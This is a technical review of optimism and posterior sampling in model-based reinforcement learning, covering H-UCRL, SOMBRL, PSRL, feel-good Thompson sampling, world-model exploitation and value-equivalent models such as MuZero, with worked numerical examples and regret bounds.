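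| Task | Episodes | State and action components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move an arm to a target | 50 | 14 and 7 | All three methods equal |
| Pusher: push an object to a target | 50 | 17 and 7 | All three methods equal |
| Sparse Reacher: reward only near the target | 50 | 14 and 7 | H-UCRL best, especially with larger penalties |
| Half-Cheetah: run forwards as fast as possible | 250 | 17 and 6 | H-UCRL best, even without a penalty |

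Optimism made no difference in the ordinary Reacher and Pusher tasks, where the reward rises steadily as the arm or the object nears its target and so guides the agent. Making the Reacher's reward sparse was enough to make the methods perform differently. The evidence comes only from simulations, with five random seeds for each comparison.

Curi and colleagues were surprised that Thompson sampling failed, and looked for an explanation. Larger ensembles did not help much. On the pendulum with ρ = 0.1, Thompson sampling found the swing-up in one run out of five with each ensemble size tested (20, 50 and 100 networks), and with ρ = 0.2 it never did. In the most informative test, they took the ensemble that H-UCRL had trained for one episode and optimised a separate policy for each of its five networks. Even the best of these policies had a predicted return of zero. With η, the planner found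 a path to the top using the same five networks.

The difference arises because the favourable network may change from one region to another. Thompson sampling uses a single network for the whole episode, whereas η can select the favourable prediction at each step. Curi and colleagues estimate that if B networks can cover the plausible outcomes of one step, covering N steps would take B^N networks. For five networks and 400 steps, that is about 10²⁸⁰ networks.

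A policy that H-UCRL learns under normal conditions may still fail when conditions change. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) adds an imaginary adversary that disturbs the agent during training. Its algorithm, RH-UCRL, chooses the agent's policy using the most favourable plausible model, then chooses the adversary's policy using the least favourable one. Both choices use hallucinated controls, limited by the same epistemic uncertainty. RH-UCRL explores with optimism but returns the policy with the best pessimistic score. When the researchers trained a new worst-case adversary against each finished policy, only RH-UCRL kept an inverted pendulum balanced. H-UCRL performed well on average in that task but poorly in the worst case.

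### Linking the imagined state to the reward

H-UCRL chooses favourable predictions one step at a time, so it may plan a path that no single plausible model could produce. Even a single step can be implausible, because η has a separate limit for each component of the state. Suppose the state has 14 components with independent Gaussian errors, and the planner moves each one by two standard deviations in its favourable direction. Each shift is plausible by itself, but the chance that all 14 are at least that favourable is about 1 in 10²³.

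Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, make a related criticism of H-UCRL, that its imagined states may be highly rewarding but unreachable. They also drop the assumption that the agent knows the reward function. Their algorithm, HOT-GP, learns the next state and the reward together in one Gaussian process with a neural network as its mean function, so the model can represent how errors in the two are correlated. To imagine a transition, it

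1. draws a reward at random from the upper part of the model's predicted range, above a threshold r_min, and
2. takes the next state that the model expects, given that reward.

In the cart example, suppose the model's reward prediction has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and its correlation with the cart's position is 0.8. If the algorithm draws a reward of 0.7, two standard deviations above the mean, the expected position rises by 0.8 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.64, from 0.5 to 1.14. If the correlation were 0, the expected position would stay at 0.5 whatever reward the algorithm drew.

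The threshold r_min is a percentile. It starts at 0.1, because early reward estimates are unreliable, and rises steadily during training to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. For a Gaussian prediction, a threshold of 0.1 raises the average imagined reward by only about 0.2 standard deviations, while 0.7 raises it by about 1.2. The added reward can still shrink as the percentile rises if the standard deviation falls fast enough. But a Gaussian process can represent noise as well as uncertainty from limited data, and if that standard deviation includes noise, more data wouldn't remove all of the optimism.

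On Half-Cheetah, HOT-GP took 250,000 steps to match the final performance that SAC, a widely used model-free method, reached after 3 million. It also did well in the tasks with sparse rewards. In a simple maze it was no better than greedy planning, but in a larger maze with several dead ends, greedy planning learned nothing useful and the most optimistic version of HOT-GP did best. Very high action penalties remained a problem. In Sparse Reacher with ρ at 0.3 or 0.5, the penalty made up as much as half of the total reward, and the agents directed much of their exploration at the penalty instead of looking for the target.

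Bayrooti and colleagues also built a task in which a robot must visit as many valuable cells as it can. HOT-GP beat H-UCRL there, even when H-UCRL had access to the true reward function. However, H-UCRL as they describe it uses a later approximation that tries several random values of η and keeps the best, instead of training η as a policy, so the comparison doesn't quite test the original algorithm. HOT-GP did worse on the same task when the researchers removed the correlation between state and reward, which supports the case for linking them. It also did worse when it planned five steps ahead in the model instead of one, which they take as evidence that optimism based on an inaccurate model harms learning.

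### A bonus instead of a favourable model

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, remove the search over models altogether. Their agent plans with the best estimate μ and adds a bonus to the reward at each step:

r(s,a) + λ‖σ(s,a)‖

The norm ‖σ‖ combines the uncertainties of all the state's components into one number. With λ = 0 the agent is greedy, and as λ grows it gives more weight to reducing its uncertainty relative to reward. The dynamics model is now the best fit to the data rather than a favourable one, and the optimism is entirely in the quantity that the planner maximises.

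In the cart example with λ = 1, SOMBRL's planner predicts that the cart will stop at 0.5 and earn no reward, but the bonus of 0.4 exceeds the 0.2 penalty for pushing, so the agent pushes. After one push the bonus is 0.097, which is less than the penalty, and the agent stops, as it did under H-UCRL. The two methods would differ if the reward began at position 10. No model within H-UCRL's limits can take the cart that far, so H-UCRL would not push at all. SOMBRL would still push once, because its bonus depends only on how uncertain the outcome is, regardless of whether any plausible outcome would earn a reward.

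The theory requires λ to be large enough that the bonus covers the model's possible error. Write U(μ, π) for the expected total of ‖σ‖ along the path that policy π takes in the model, and U(p⋆, π) for the total along its real path. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model and a suitable λ, the error in the predicted return is at most λU(μ, π) and also at most λU(p⋆, π). If π is the policy that the planner chooses, then

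J(p⋆, π⋆) ≤ J(μ, π⋆) + λU(μ, π⋆) ≤ J(μ, π) + λU(μ, π).

The first step uses the limit on the error, and the second holds because π maximises predicted reward plus bonus. Predicted return plus bonus is therefore at least the best true return, even though the model may underestimate returns. The same limits also imply that the regret in one episode is at most (λ² + 2λ)U(p⋆, π). As with UCRL2, the agent can lose a lot of reward only where it is also collecting data that reduce its uncertainty.

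For K episodes of H steps, this leads to a regret bound of order H³ Γ^(3/2) √K, where Γ is the information gain. The bound now grows with the cube of the episode length instead of exponentially. The improvement relies on Gaussian noise in the environment, because if μ and f differ by much less than the noise, they predict almost the same distribution of next states. A theoretical algorithm from 2020 has a bound smaller by a factor of √Γ, but it requires the intractable search over models.

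The λ in the theorem is usually far too large to use. It is proportional to the episode length and to β, and inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. With 200 steps, four state components, β = 2, noise of 0.1, and rewards and uncertainties of at most 1, the formula gives λ = 12,000. At that setting, the bonus would outweigh a reward of 1 until the agent's uncertainty fell below about 0.0001. In their larger experiments, Sukhija and colleagues instead tune λ automatically and measure uncertainty with neural ensembles. The bonus still shrinks as the networks' predictions converge, but the regret bound no longer applies.

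With Gaussian processes on two simple tasks, SOMBRL did better than H-UCRL, which needed about three times as much computing time. Sukhija and colleagues attribute H-UCRL's weaker results to the difficulty of optimising η. The extra controls also matter more for complex robots. H-UCRL would need 88 controls for a simulated humanoid with 67 state components and 21 actions, whereas SOMBRL keeps the original 21 and learned the task.

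Sukhija and colleagues also added the bonus to Dreamer, in tasks where the agent sees only images. The bonus made little difference in most of these tasks. The exceptions included Venture, an Atari game with sparse rewards in which ordinary Dreamer scored nothing. When they added a penalty for large actions to two of the control tasks, ordinary Dreamer failed at both, while the version with the bonus earned much higher returns.

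The last test used a real remote-controlled car, which had to drift into a parking position and received a reward only when it came close. The version with the bonus learned the manoeuvre in 20 attempts. Without the bonus, the same method succeeded in one of five training runs, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was.

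## Sampling models and favouring the valuable ones

UCRL2 and H-UCRL both search for the most favourable model that the data allow. In posterior sampling, the agent instead draws one model at random, with more probable models more likely to be drawn, and plans as if that model were true. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, trace the idea to Thompson (1933) and its use in reinforcement learning, known as PSRL, to Strens (2000).

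### One draw per episode

The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models that expresses what it considers likely before it has any data. Multiplying each model's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed data, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. In each episode, PSRL

1. draws one model from the posterior,
2. finds the policy that is best in that model, and
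3. follows this policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior.

For small environments, the usual prior over transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which can be updated by counting. Every possible next state starts with a count of 1, and each observed transition adds 1. The higher the total count, the closer the sampled probabilities are to the observed frequencies.

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.6, and another gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability q. The agent has tried the second action four times and succeeded once. With a uniform prior, its average estimate of q is 1/3, so a greedy agent would never try that action again. But the posterior gives an 8.7% chance that q exceeds 0.6, so PSRL tries the action in the next episode with a probability of 8.7%. After 10 successes in 40 tries, that probability falls to about 1 in 250,000. PSRL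 tries each action with the probability that it is the best one, so it needs no bonus for unfamiliar actions. It samples a value of q rather than the result of the next try, so its plans don't assume lucky outcomes.

Osband and Van Roy describe this as optimism that holds on average. They split the regret of an episode into two parts, where p is the drawn model and π is its best policy:

J(p⋆, π⋆) − J(p⋆, π) = [ J(p⋆, π⋆) − J(p, π) ] + [ J(p, π) − J(p⋆, π) ]

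The second bracket is the gap between prediction and outcome, which shrinks as the agent collects data along its path. Optimistic algorithms keep the first bracket at or below zero by choosing a sufficiently favourable model. In PSRL the first bracket is zero on average because, given the data, the true model and the drawn model have the same distribution. In the example, the best available reward is the larger of 0.6 and q. Its posterior average is 0.6075 for both the drawn model and the true one. Planning with the average estimate of q would give only 0.6.

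This average is also taken over all the environments possible under the prior, and regret averaged this way is called Bayesian regret. Suppose a proof that uses the same two brackets shows that an optimistic algorithm's regret is at most f, with failure probability 1/T. Osband and Van Roy prove that PSRL's Bayesian regret is then at most 2f + 2. The result applies even to optimistic algorithms that nobody could run, because PSRL never constructs a confidence set and only has to plan in one known model per episode.

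### Separate intervals are loose when combined

PSRL can also do much better than the factor of two suggests. Osband and Van Roy attribute the gap to the shape of the confidence sets in algorithms like UCRL2, which build a separate interval for each state and action. They illustrate this with an environment that has only one action. From the start state, the agent moves to one of many states with equal probability. Half of these states give a reward of 1 and the others give 0, so the expected reward is 0.5.

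Suppose there are 100 such states, and the agent knows the transitions but not the rewards. After 1,000 episodes it has visited each state about 10 times. If the margin for a single reward is c/√10, or about 0.32c, an optimistic planner raises all 100 rewards by 0.32c and overestimates the expected reward by the same amount. But all 100 estimates are very unlikely to be too low at once. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the margin for the average should be 0.32c/√100, or 0.032c. Using separate intervals makes that margin too wide by a factor of 10, the square root of the number of states.

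Geometrically, the intervals form a box, while the plausible combinations of errors fill an ellipse. The optimistic planner picks a corner of the box, far outside the ellipse. PSRL samples some rewards too high and others too low, and these errors cancel much as the real ones do. Optimism causes a similar problem over time when an algorithm applies it separately to each step of an episode.

In simulations with 1,000 episodes of data, UCRL2's value estimates became far too high as the number of states grew, even when Osband and Van Roy gave it the true transition probabilities. PSRL's estimates remained stable.

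An optimistic algorithm could in principle search the ellipse instead of the box. In a related class of problems this search can be NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known, and Osband and Van Roy expected that any optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as PSRL would probably be intractable. This was too pessimistic about how regret grows. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, cite a new result by Azar and colleagues for episodes of fixed length H, in which an optimistic form of value iteration achieves regret of order √(HSAT) for large enough T. The algorithm, UCBVI, adds a bonus to the estimated values instead of searching for favourable transition probabilities, and it is easy to compute in small environments.

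### The chain experiment

Osband and Van Roy tested how learning time grows with problem size, using a chain of N states and episodes of N steps. The agent starts at one end and can go left or right. Going right at every step is the best policy, and every other policy has an expected reward of zero. An agent that explores inefficiently needs on the order of 2^N episodes, or about 10³⁰ for a chain of 100 states.

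The experiments compared UCRL2, PSRL and Gaussian PSRL, a variant that adds random noise to the estimated value of each action instead of drawing a whole model. The chains had between 2 and 100 states, with ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes each. Learning time was the number of episodes until the average regret per episode fell to 0.1. Because S and H both equal N here, a regret bound implies that learning time grows as a particular power of N.

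| Algorithm | Order of regret | Predicted learning time | Effect of doubling the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | HS√(AT) | N⁵ | 32 times longer |
| Gaussian PSRL | H√(SAT) | N⁴ | 16 times longer |
| PSRL | √(HSAT) (conjectured) | N³ | 8 times longer |

The measured learning times matched these powers almost exactly, and both sampling methods found the best policy with every seed at every length. Osband and Van Roy chose hard chains, so PSRL's success did not depend on drawing easy environments from the prior. The comparison is less conclusive about optimism in general, since UCRL3 later achieved much narrower intervals than UCRL2.

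Posterior sampling did much worse in Curi and colleagues' pendulum experiments, which used an ensemble of neural networks to approximate the posterior. Such an ensemble may contain no favourable model, but in a small environment the exact posterior gives some probability to every possible model, so a favourable one can eventually be sampled.

### Good on average, bad in one environment

An algorithm with low Bayesian regret can still do very badly in an environment with low prior probability, because that environment hardly affects the average. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two actions and N candidate models, all equally probable at first. The first action gives a reward of 0.5 in every model. The second gives a reward of 1 in the true model and less than 0.5 in the others.

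With a million models, the agent almost always draws a wrong one and takes the first action. It receives 0.5, as every model predicts, so the posterior doesn't change. It learns only when it draws the true model, and the chance that this never happens in 10,000 steps is 99%. The expected loss over those steps is about 4,950 out of a possible 5,000. This is like the decoy that traps greedy agents, except that here the agent will escape if it has enough time.

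Averaging over the prior hides the problem. If the second action is better, the agent loses about 500,000 units on average before first trying it. But the prior gives this environment a probability of one in a million, so it adds only 0.5 to the Bayesian regret. The argument that the first bracket is zero on average fails for a fixed environment. Here the true best reward is 1, while the best reward in a drawn model is nearly always 0.5.

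Zhang's example uses a specially chosen list of models, so it does not show that PSRL fails with the broad Dirichlet priors of the chain experiment. Osband and Van Roy thought a guarantee for every environment might be possible with such priors. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet proved a worst-case regret bound for plain PSRL, and that the variants with near-optimal worst-case guarantees all add optimism.

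Boone and colleagues instead use the drawn model only to decide when to explore. If its best policy is also best in the model estimated from the data, the agent follows the estimated model's best policy. Otherwise, it spends the episode on a fixed exploration policy that has some chance of visiting every reachable state and action. In any environment with a single best policy, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The constant depends on how much reward the agent loses by following the exploration policy and how much information it gains. Choosing a good exploration policy automatically remains an open problem.

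### Drawing several models

A simple way to add optimism is to draw more than once and keep the most favourable result. If each draw has at least a 1 in 10 chance of being as favourable as the truth, then ten draws have at least a 65% chance of including one that is, and 44 draws have at least a 99% chance.

Agrawal and Jia apply this to the setting of UCRL2, with a finite diameter D and no resets. For each state and action, they draw several transition distributions, and the number of draws is roughly proportional to S. They also divide the Dirichlet counts by a logarithmic factor, which makes the draws more varied. The planner treats each draw as a separate version of the action and picks the best one, much as UCRL2 picks from its intervals. For actions that have been tried only a few times, a simpler rule lowers every estimated probability by a margin and adds the total removed to one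 randomly chosen next state.

The regret bound Agrawal and Jia announced in 2017 was of order D√(SAT), better than UCRL2's by a factor of √S. It relied on a lemma that the distance between estimated and true transition probabilities does not grow with the number of possible next states. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) argued against this lemma in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*. Suppose an action leads to each of 101 states with equal probability. After a large number n of tries, the typical distance is about 8/√n, but under the lemma it would be below 2.45/√n in 95% of cases. In the journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Agrawal and Jia (2023) give a bound of order DS√(AT), the same as UCRL2's.

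The dispute may also affect Osband and Van Roy's H√(SAT) bound on Bayesian regret, because their proof treats the error as independent of S, although the values that multiply it depend on the same random draw. Boone and colleagues still cite the older rate, HS√(AT), as the established one for PSRL.

Other methods, such as HOT-GP, sample favourable possibilities without an exact posterior. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020) adds several random noise values to the estimated rewards and transitions, and the planner uses the most favourable ones. The noise for a state and action shrinks as the agent visits them more often. For small environments, the paper proves regret bounds of order HS√(SAT), or HS√(AT) if the noise affects only the rewards.

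For larger problems, Pacchiano and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and chose the most favourable prediction at each step. The planner tended to select the least accurate networks, because their predictions were the most extreme, so they excluded networks whose predictions were too far from the ensemble's average. On a simple balancing task with ten networks, this reduced the average learning time from 5,850 steps to 3,300. With three networks and no exclusions, the average was 2,000 steps. Adding networks can give the planner more errors to exploit, unlike adding draws from a correct posterior, which makes optimism more reliable.

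### Weighting models by their value

Zhang's remedy changes the distribution from which the agent draws models. After each step, the agent adjusts each model's weight for how well it fits the data, as usual, but also multiplies it by exp(λf), where f is the highest reward the model predicts was available at that step, usually capped at some level. This extra weighting, which Zhang calls the "feel-good" term, favours models that predict high rewards.

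In the example with a million models, the true model predicts a best reward of 1 and the others 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the odds in favour of the true model grow by a factor of e^0.005 at every step, even while the agent takes the first action and learns nothing. The odds become even after about 2,760 steps, but the agent will probably have tried the second action well before then, and the resulting data will raise the odds of the true model further.

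For K actions, T steps and N models that include the true one, Zhang proves that regret is at most 4√((K + 2)T ln N) in every environment. For 10,000 steps in the example, the bound is about 2,970, whereas plain sampling loses 4,950 on average. The corresponding λ is 0.0093 and shrinks as 1/√T for longer runs. Zhang also suggests starting with a large λ and letting it decay to zero, but the general proof doesn't cover this. In the example, it would keep the total loss bounded however long the agent runs.

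Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, extend the idea to learned dynamics models. Let V(p) be the model's own optimal value, the highest return J(p, π) that any policy can achieve in p. If every episode starts in the same state, then before episode t the agent draws a model with probability

Pₜ(p) ∝ P₀(p) · exp( Σ ℓᵢ(p) ) · exp( γ (t − 1) V(p) )

where the sum runs over the previous t − 1 episodes. P₀ is the prior. The second factor measures the fit to the data. Each episode contributes the transition from one randomly chosen step, with

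ℓᵢ(p) = (1/6) ln p(s'|s,a) − (1/6)( r̂(s,a) − r )²

where r̂ is the model's predicted reward and r is the observed one. The third factor favours models in which the agent could do well. If starting states vary, the exponent is instead γ times the sum of the model's optimal values for the past starting states.

### When the data outweigh the value factor

The value factor resembles self-serving optimism, since it makes a model more probable just because it predicts more reward. Whether this optimism lasts depends on γ, as an example with two equally probable models shows. Suppose each episode consists of a single choice between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one, which leads to a goal with a reward of 1 with a true probability of 0.5. In the optimistic model, this probability is 0.9. The optimal value is therefore 0.6 in the true model and 0.9 in the optimistic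 one.

Each try of the risky action gives the true model an average advantage in log-likelihood of

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51,

or 0.085 after multiplying by 1/6. Consider first a value factor with a fixed total weight, exp(20V(p)). Its advantage for the optimistic model is 20 × 0.3 = 6, so before any data that model is favoured by e⁶, or about 400 to 1. After 71 tries the data have cancelled this advantage, and after 200 tries the odds are about 60,000 to 1 against the optimistic model. A larger weight would only delay this.

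But the total weight in Agarwal and Zhang's formula is not fixed. It grows by γ in every episode. After t episodes, of which n included the risky action, the log-odds of the optimistic model are on average about

0.3γt − 0.085n.

Whenever the agent takes the safe action, the first term grows and the second does not, so the agent eventually draws the optimistic model again. The two terms balance when it takes the risky action in a fraction 3.5γ of episodes. With γ = 0.1, that is 35% of episodes, however long the agent runs, and each one loses 0.1 on average. With γ = 0.5, the value factor favours the optimistic model by 0.15 per episode, while the data count against it by at most 0.085. The agent then still favours the optimistic model even if it takes the risky action every time, and no amount of experience corrects this.

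The weight γ therefore has to be smaller when the agent will run for longer. If γ = √(ln 2/T), the agent takes the risky action about 290 times in 10,000 episodes and loses about 29 units. In a million episodes it loses about 290 units. The total value weight γT grows only as √T, while evidence against a false model grows in proportion to the number of informative tries, so the loss per episode tends to zero.

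### The decoupling condition

With many possible models, there is a further requirement: the data the agent collects must help correct the errors that affect its plans. Agarwal and Zhang express this with a decoupling coefficient c. In simplified form, for any distribution over models, the condition at each step is

E[ B(p, πₚ) ] ≤ √( c · E[ D(p, π) ] ) + ε

Here πₚ is the best policy in p, and B is the error in p's prediction of value along the path of πₚ. D is the squared error in p's predicted rewards and transitions along the path of π, the policy that collects the data. For transitions, this is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. The same model determines both the path and the prediction on the left, whereas on the right the agent can test each model on data it collected without using that particular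 model to choose the path.

If a lock has K possible combinations and each model predicts that a different one opens it, trying one combination reveals little about the others, so c may be as large as K. In Zhang's version of the condition for single choices, c is never larger than the number of actions.

For a finite set of M models that includes the true one, a uniform prior, episodes of H steps and total rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem gives

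regret after T episodes ≤ (ln M)/γ + 2γT + 5H²cγT + HTε.

This holds for γ up to 0.5. The first term is the regret from too little optimism, since the agent takes longer to favour valuable models when γ is small. The next two are the regret from too much optimism. At γ = 0.5 the second term alone equals T, the most the agent could lose, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The best γ is roughly √(ln M/T) divided by H√c. With that choice, regret grows as √T if ε is negligible.

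One case with a small c is that of low witness rank. There, a model's value error on the states that another model's policy reaches depends on two lists of d numbers, one for each model. The rank d can be small even when the number of states is enormous. For K actions, the agent follows the drawn model's policy up to a random step and then takes an action uniformly at random. To find a policy within ε of the best, it needs a number of episodes of order

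H² d K ln M / (κ² ε²),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that describes how clearly value errors show up as errors in prediction. With H = 10, d = 5, K = 4, κ = 1, a million models and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.8 million episodes, ignoring constants. Squaring the number of models to 10¹² would only double it, and the number of states doesn't appear at all.

Agarwal and Zhang assume that the agent can plan perfectly in any model and draw exactly from the weighted posterior, and they report no experiments. Zhang tested the feel-good term on a simulated problem with 100 parameters, using approximate draws, and found that it reduced average regret. For large neural networks, keeping a single model and adding the value term to its fitting criterion is usually more practical.

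## Three ways reward can distort a learned model's predictions

UCRL2, H-UCRL and feel-good sampling all let reward influence which model the agent plans with, but limit that influence. Many practical agents are not designed this way, yet reward can still distort their models' predictions in three ways. A policy may exploit errors in a model trained only to predict. Training may make a model accurate about value but not about anything else. Or training may adjust the model's parameters to raise the return it predicts. Only the third mechanism is self-serving optimism, though people often confuse it with the other two.

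### Why planning favours overestimates

Model exploitation can occur even when nothing biases how the model learns. Suppose a planner picks whichever route has the highest predicted reward. A familiar route is worth 10, and the model predicts this exactly. Each of 20 unfamiliar routes is worth 8, and the model's predictions for them have independent Gaussian errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Each unfamiliar route has only a 16% chance of looking better than the familiar one, but the chance that at least one does is 97%. The highest of the 20 predictions is 11.7 on average. The planner therefore nearly always picks an unfamiliar route and loses 2 units of reward, even though the model predicted a gain.

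The errors average zero over all the routes, so a test on randomly chosen routes would find no bias. The bias comes from taking the maximum. For any set of noisy estimates Ĵ(π),

E[ max over π of Ĵ(π) ] ≥ max over π of E[ Ĵ(π) ],

because the maximum tends to pick out positive errors. Searching more widely makes this worse. With 200 unfamiliar routes, the highest prediction averages 13.5. A more accurate model helps a lot: with 20 routes and a standard deviation of 0.5, the planner would choose wrongly about once in 1,600 cases.

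A learned model's errors are usually largest where data are scarce, and *RENEW* notes that exploitation is concentrated there. Errors also build up over long imagined trajectories. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train robot policies inside a model that generates video, and they give two reasons for this. The model bases each prediction on its own earlier output, and the policy, as it improves, moves away from the behaviour that supplied the training data. In one of their examples, the video shows a successful grasp while the real robot fails.

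### Exploitation in two games

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase "model exploitation" became established only after 2018, although researchers had described the problem in similar terms since the 1990s. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) helped establish the phrase with *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a neural network on random play in a version of Doom where the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. The network learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside this imitation of the game. In early trials, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, and it could even make fireballs disappear as they formed.

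Ha and Schmidhuber varied the randomness of the model's predictions with a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller scored 2,086 in the model and 193 in the real game, where random play scores 210. At that setting the modelled monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so almost any policy would have scored very well in the model, and exploitation alone doesn't explain the gap. At a temperature of 1, the controller scored 1,145 in the model and 868 in the real game. At 1.15 the model was pessimistic, with scores of 918 and 1,092. The added randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, but it also made the modelled game harder than the real one.

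A much more recent case shows how hard exploitation can be to notice. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. After every update, the policy played 60 real games on its stronger side against the game's built-in opponent. In two training runs, it repeatedly reached about 30 wins and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. During these collapses, reward inside the model correlated with real wins at only 0.23, while kills in the real game correlated with them at 0.84. The policy was learning not to fight, because the training reward penalised deaths and the model gave heroes too much credit for gaining experience safely.

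An early version of the model predicted about the right number of tower falls on the recorded games used to train it, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games. Retraining on the policy's newest games reduced this to 1.16 times, but the collapses had happened during such retraining. They stopped after Kieto removed the penalty for deaths and added one for straying from the policy with the best record in real games. The final policy won 70% of its real games on one side of the map and none on the other. The supplied opponent also loses every game from that losing side when it plays itself. The paper is a single-author preprint about one game and one opponent, and Kieto did not repeat the main training runs with other random seeds.

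A predictive model can also be optimistic before any planner searches it. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot world models on action sequences that had been confirmed to fail when run. A model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted success for about 80% of one set of 484 failures. Xu and colleagues argue that a model can fit such data without learning what a different action would have done in the same situation. When they added altered versions of successful demonstrations, including many that failed, the rate fell to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained models. But a lower rate doesn't by itself show that a model is accurate. On another set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes.

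### How far ahead a planner can safely look

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second is truly better. This is different from optimism, because a model that overestimates every policy by the same amount still ranks them correctly, and a model that underestimates every policy can rank them wrongly.

The paper's main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies whose action probabilities can vary continuously. Unless the model ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, or ranks them all as equal, it reverses the order of at least one pair. The proof shows that, outside these two cases, some small change to a policy raises the predicted return and lowers the true one. This holds even among policies that are close to the best.

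The reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also gives conditions that rule out large ones. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each later step's reward counts for a fraction γ of the one before. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) steps. Let δ be the largest error in any transition distribution, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If δ is 0.01 and the effective horizon is at most 11 steps, the model cannot favor one policy by more than 1 unit of total discounted reward while the other is more than 1 unit better in the environment. Extending this guarantee to 101 steps, about nine times the horizon, would require reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001.

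Short horizons seem to help in practice too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task where an agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences across three random seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests the differences are small because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

### Training a model to get values right

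The models in these examples were trained to predict accurately, but an agent uses a model to find a good policy. This difference is called objective mismatch. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that a very accurate model can lead to poor decisions if its few errors are in critical states, and that a bad model can be good enough when the policy never visits the states it gets wrong. One response is to train the model directly to reduce the errors that affect value.

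In the analysis of UCRL2, the gap between predicted and true return was a sum of differences between two averages of the next state's value, one under the model and one under the true dynamics. A value-aware loss penalises the square of that difference:

( Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') − Σ p⋆(s'|s,a) V(s') )²

The agent doesn't know p⋆, but it can use the values of the next states it has observed.

In the earlier example, an action leads to three states worth 10, 6 and 0. If their true probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the true average is 5. Predicting either 7 or 3 gives a loss of 4, and training moves either prediction toward 5. Information about reward reaches the model's parameters through V, but the loss penalizes equally large overestimates and underestimates by the same amount.

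A model can reach zero loss and still be wrong about everything except value. If it assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 to the three states, it matches the true average of 5 but never predicts the middle state, which occurs half the time. This does no harm as long as the values stay the same. If the agent changes its policy and the middle state becomes worthless, the true average falls to 2, but the model still predicts 5.

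Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. They start from a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for these sets if, for every policy π and function v, they agree in every state on

E[ r(s,a) + γ v(s') ],

where π chooses the action a and the model generates s'. In the example, the model and the truth are equivalent for the original values but not for the new ones. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, enlarging the two sets reduces the number of equivalent models until only the true dynamics remain. A small model may therefore be sufficient for a few policies, even though it would be a poor simulator of the environment.

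### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero is an agent that learns a model of this kind. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, without using the rules of the game in its search. One network encodes the current observation as a list of numbers. A second takes this list and an action and produces a new list and a predicted reward. The lists don't have to match anything in the real game. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives the loss as the sum of the errors in the predicted policy, value and reward over the next K steps.

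The target for the reward is the one the agent actually received, and the target for the policy is how often the agent's search tried each action. The target for the value is

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿv,

where v is the search's own estimate of the value n steps later. Training pulls each prediction towards its target from either side. But because the search uses the learned model, an overestimate in the model can also raise v and so enter the target. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals using only recorded data, avoids this by training its model solely on returns calculated from the record.

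In theory, a loss like MuZero's can produce a good model for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) requires only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy in a set, and shows that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits how wrong those values can be. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close real agents come to correct values. They trained 30 agents on each of the simple control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the models' predicted rewards with the true ones for the same actions.

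Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but errors grew with the number of steps, even for the policy that had collected the training data. Errors were larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later, which limits how much planning can improve a policy.

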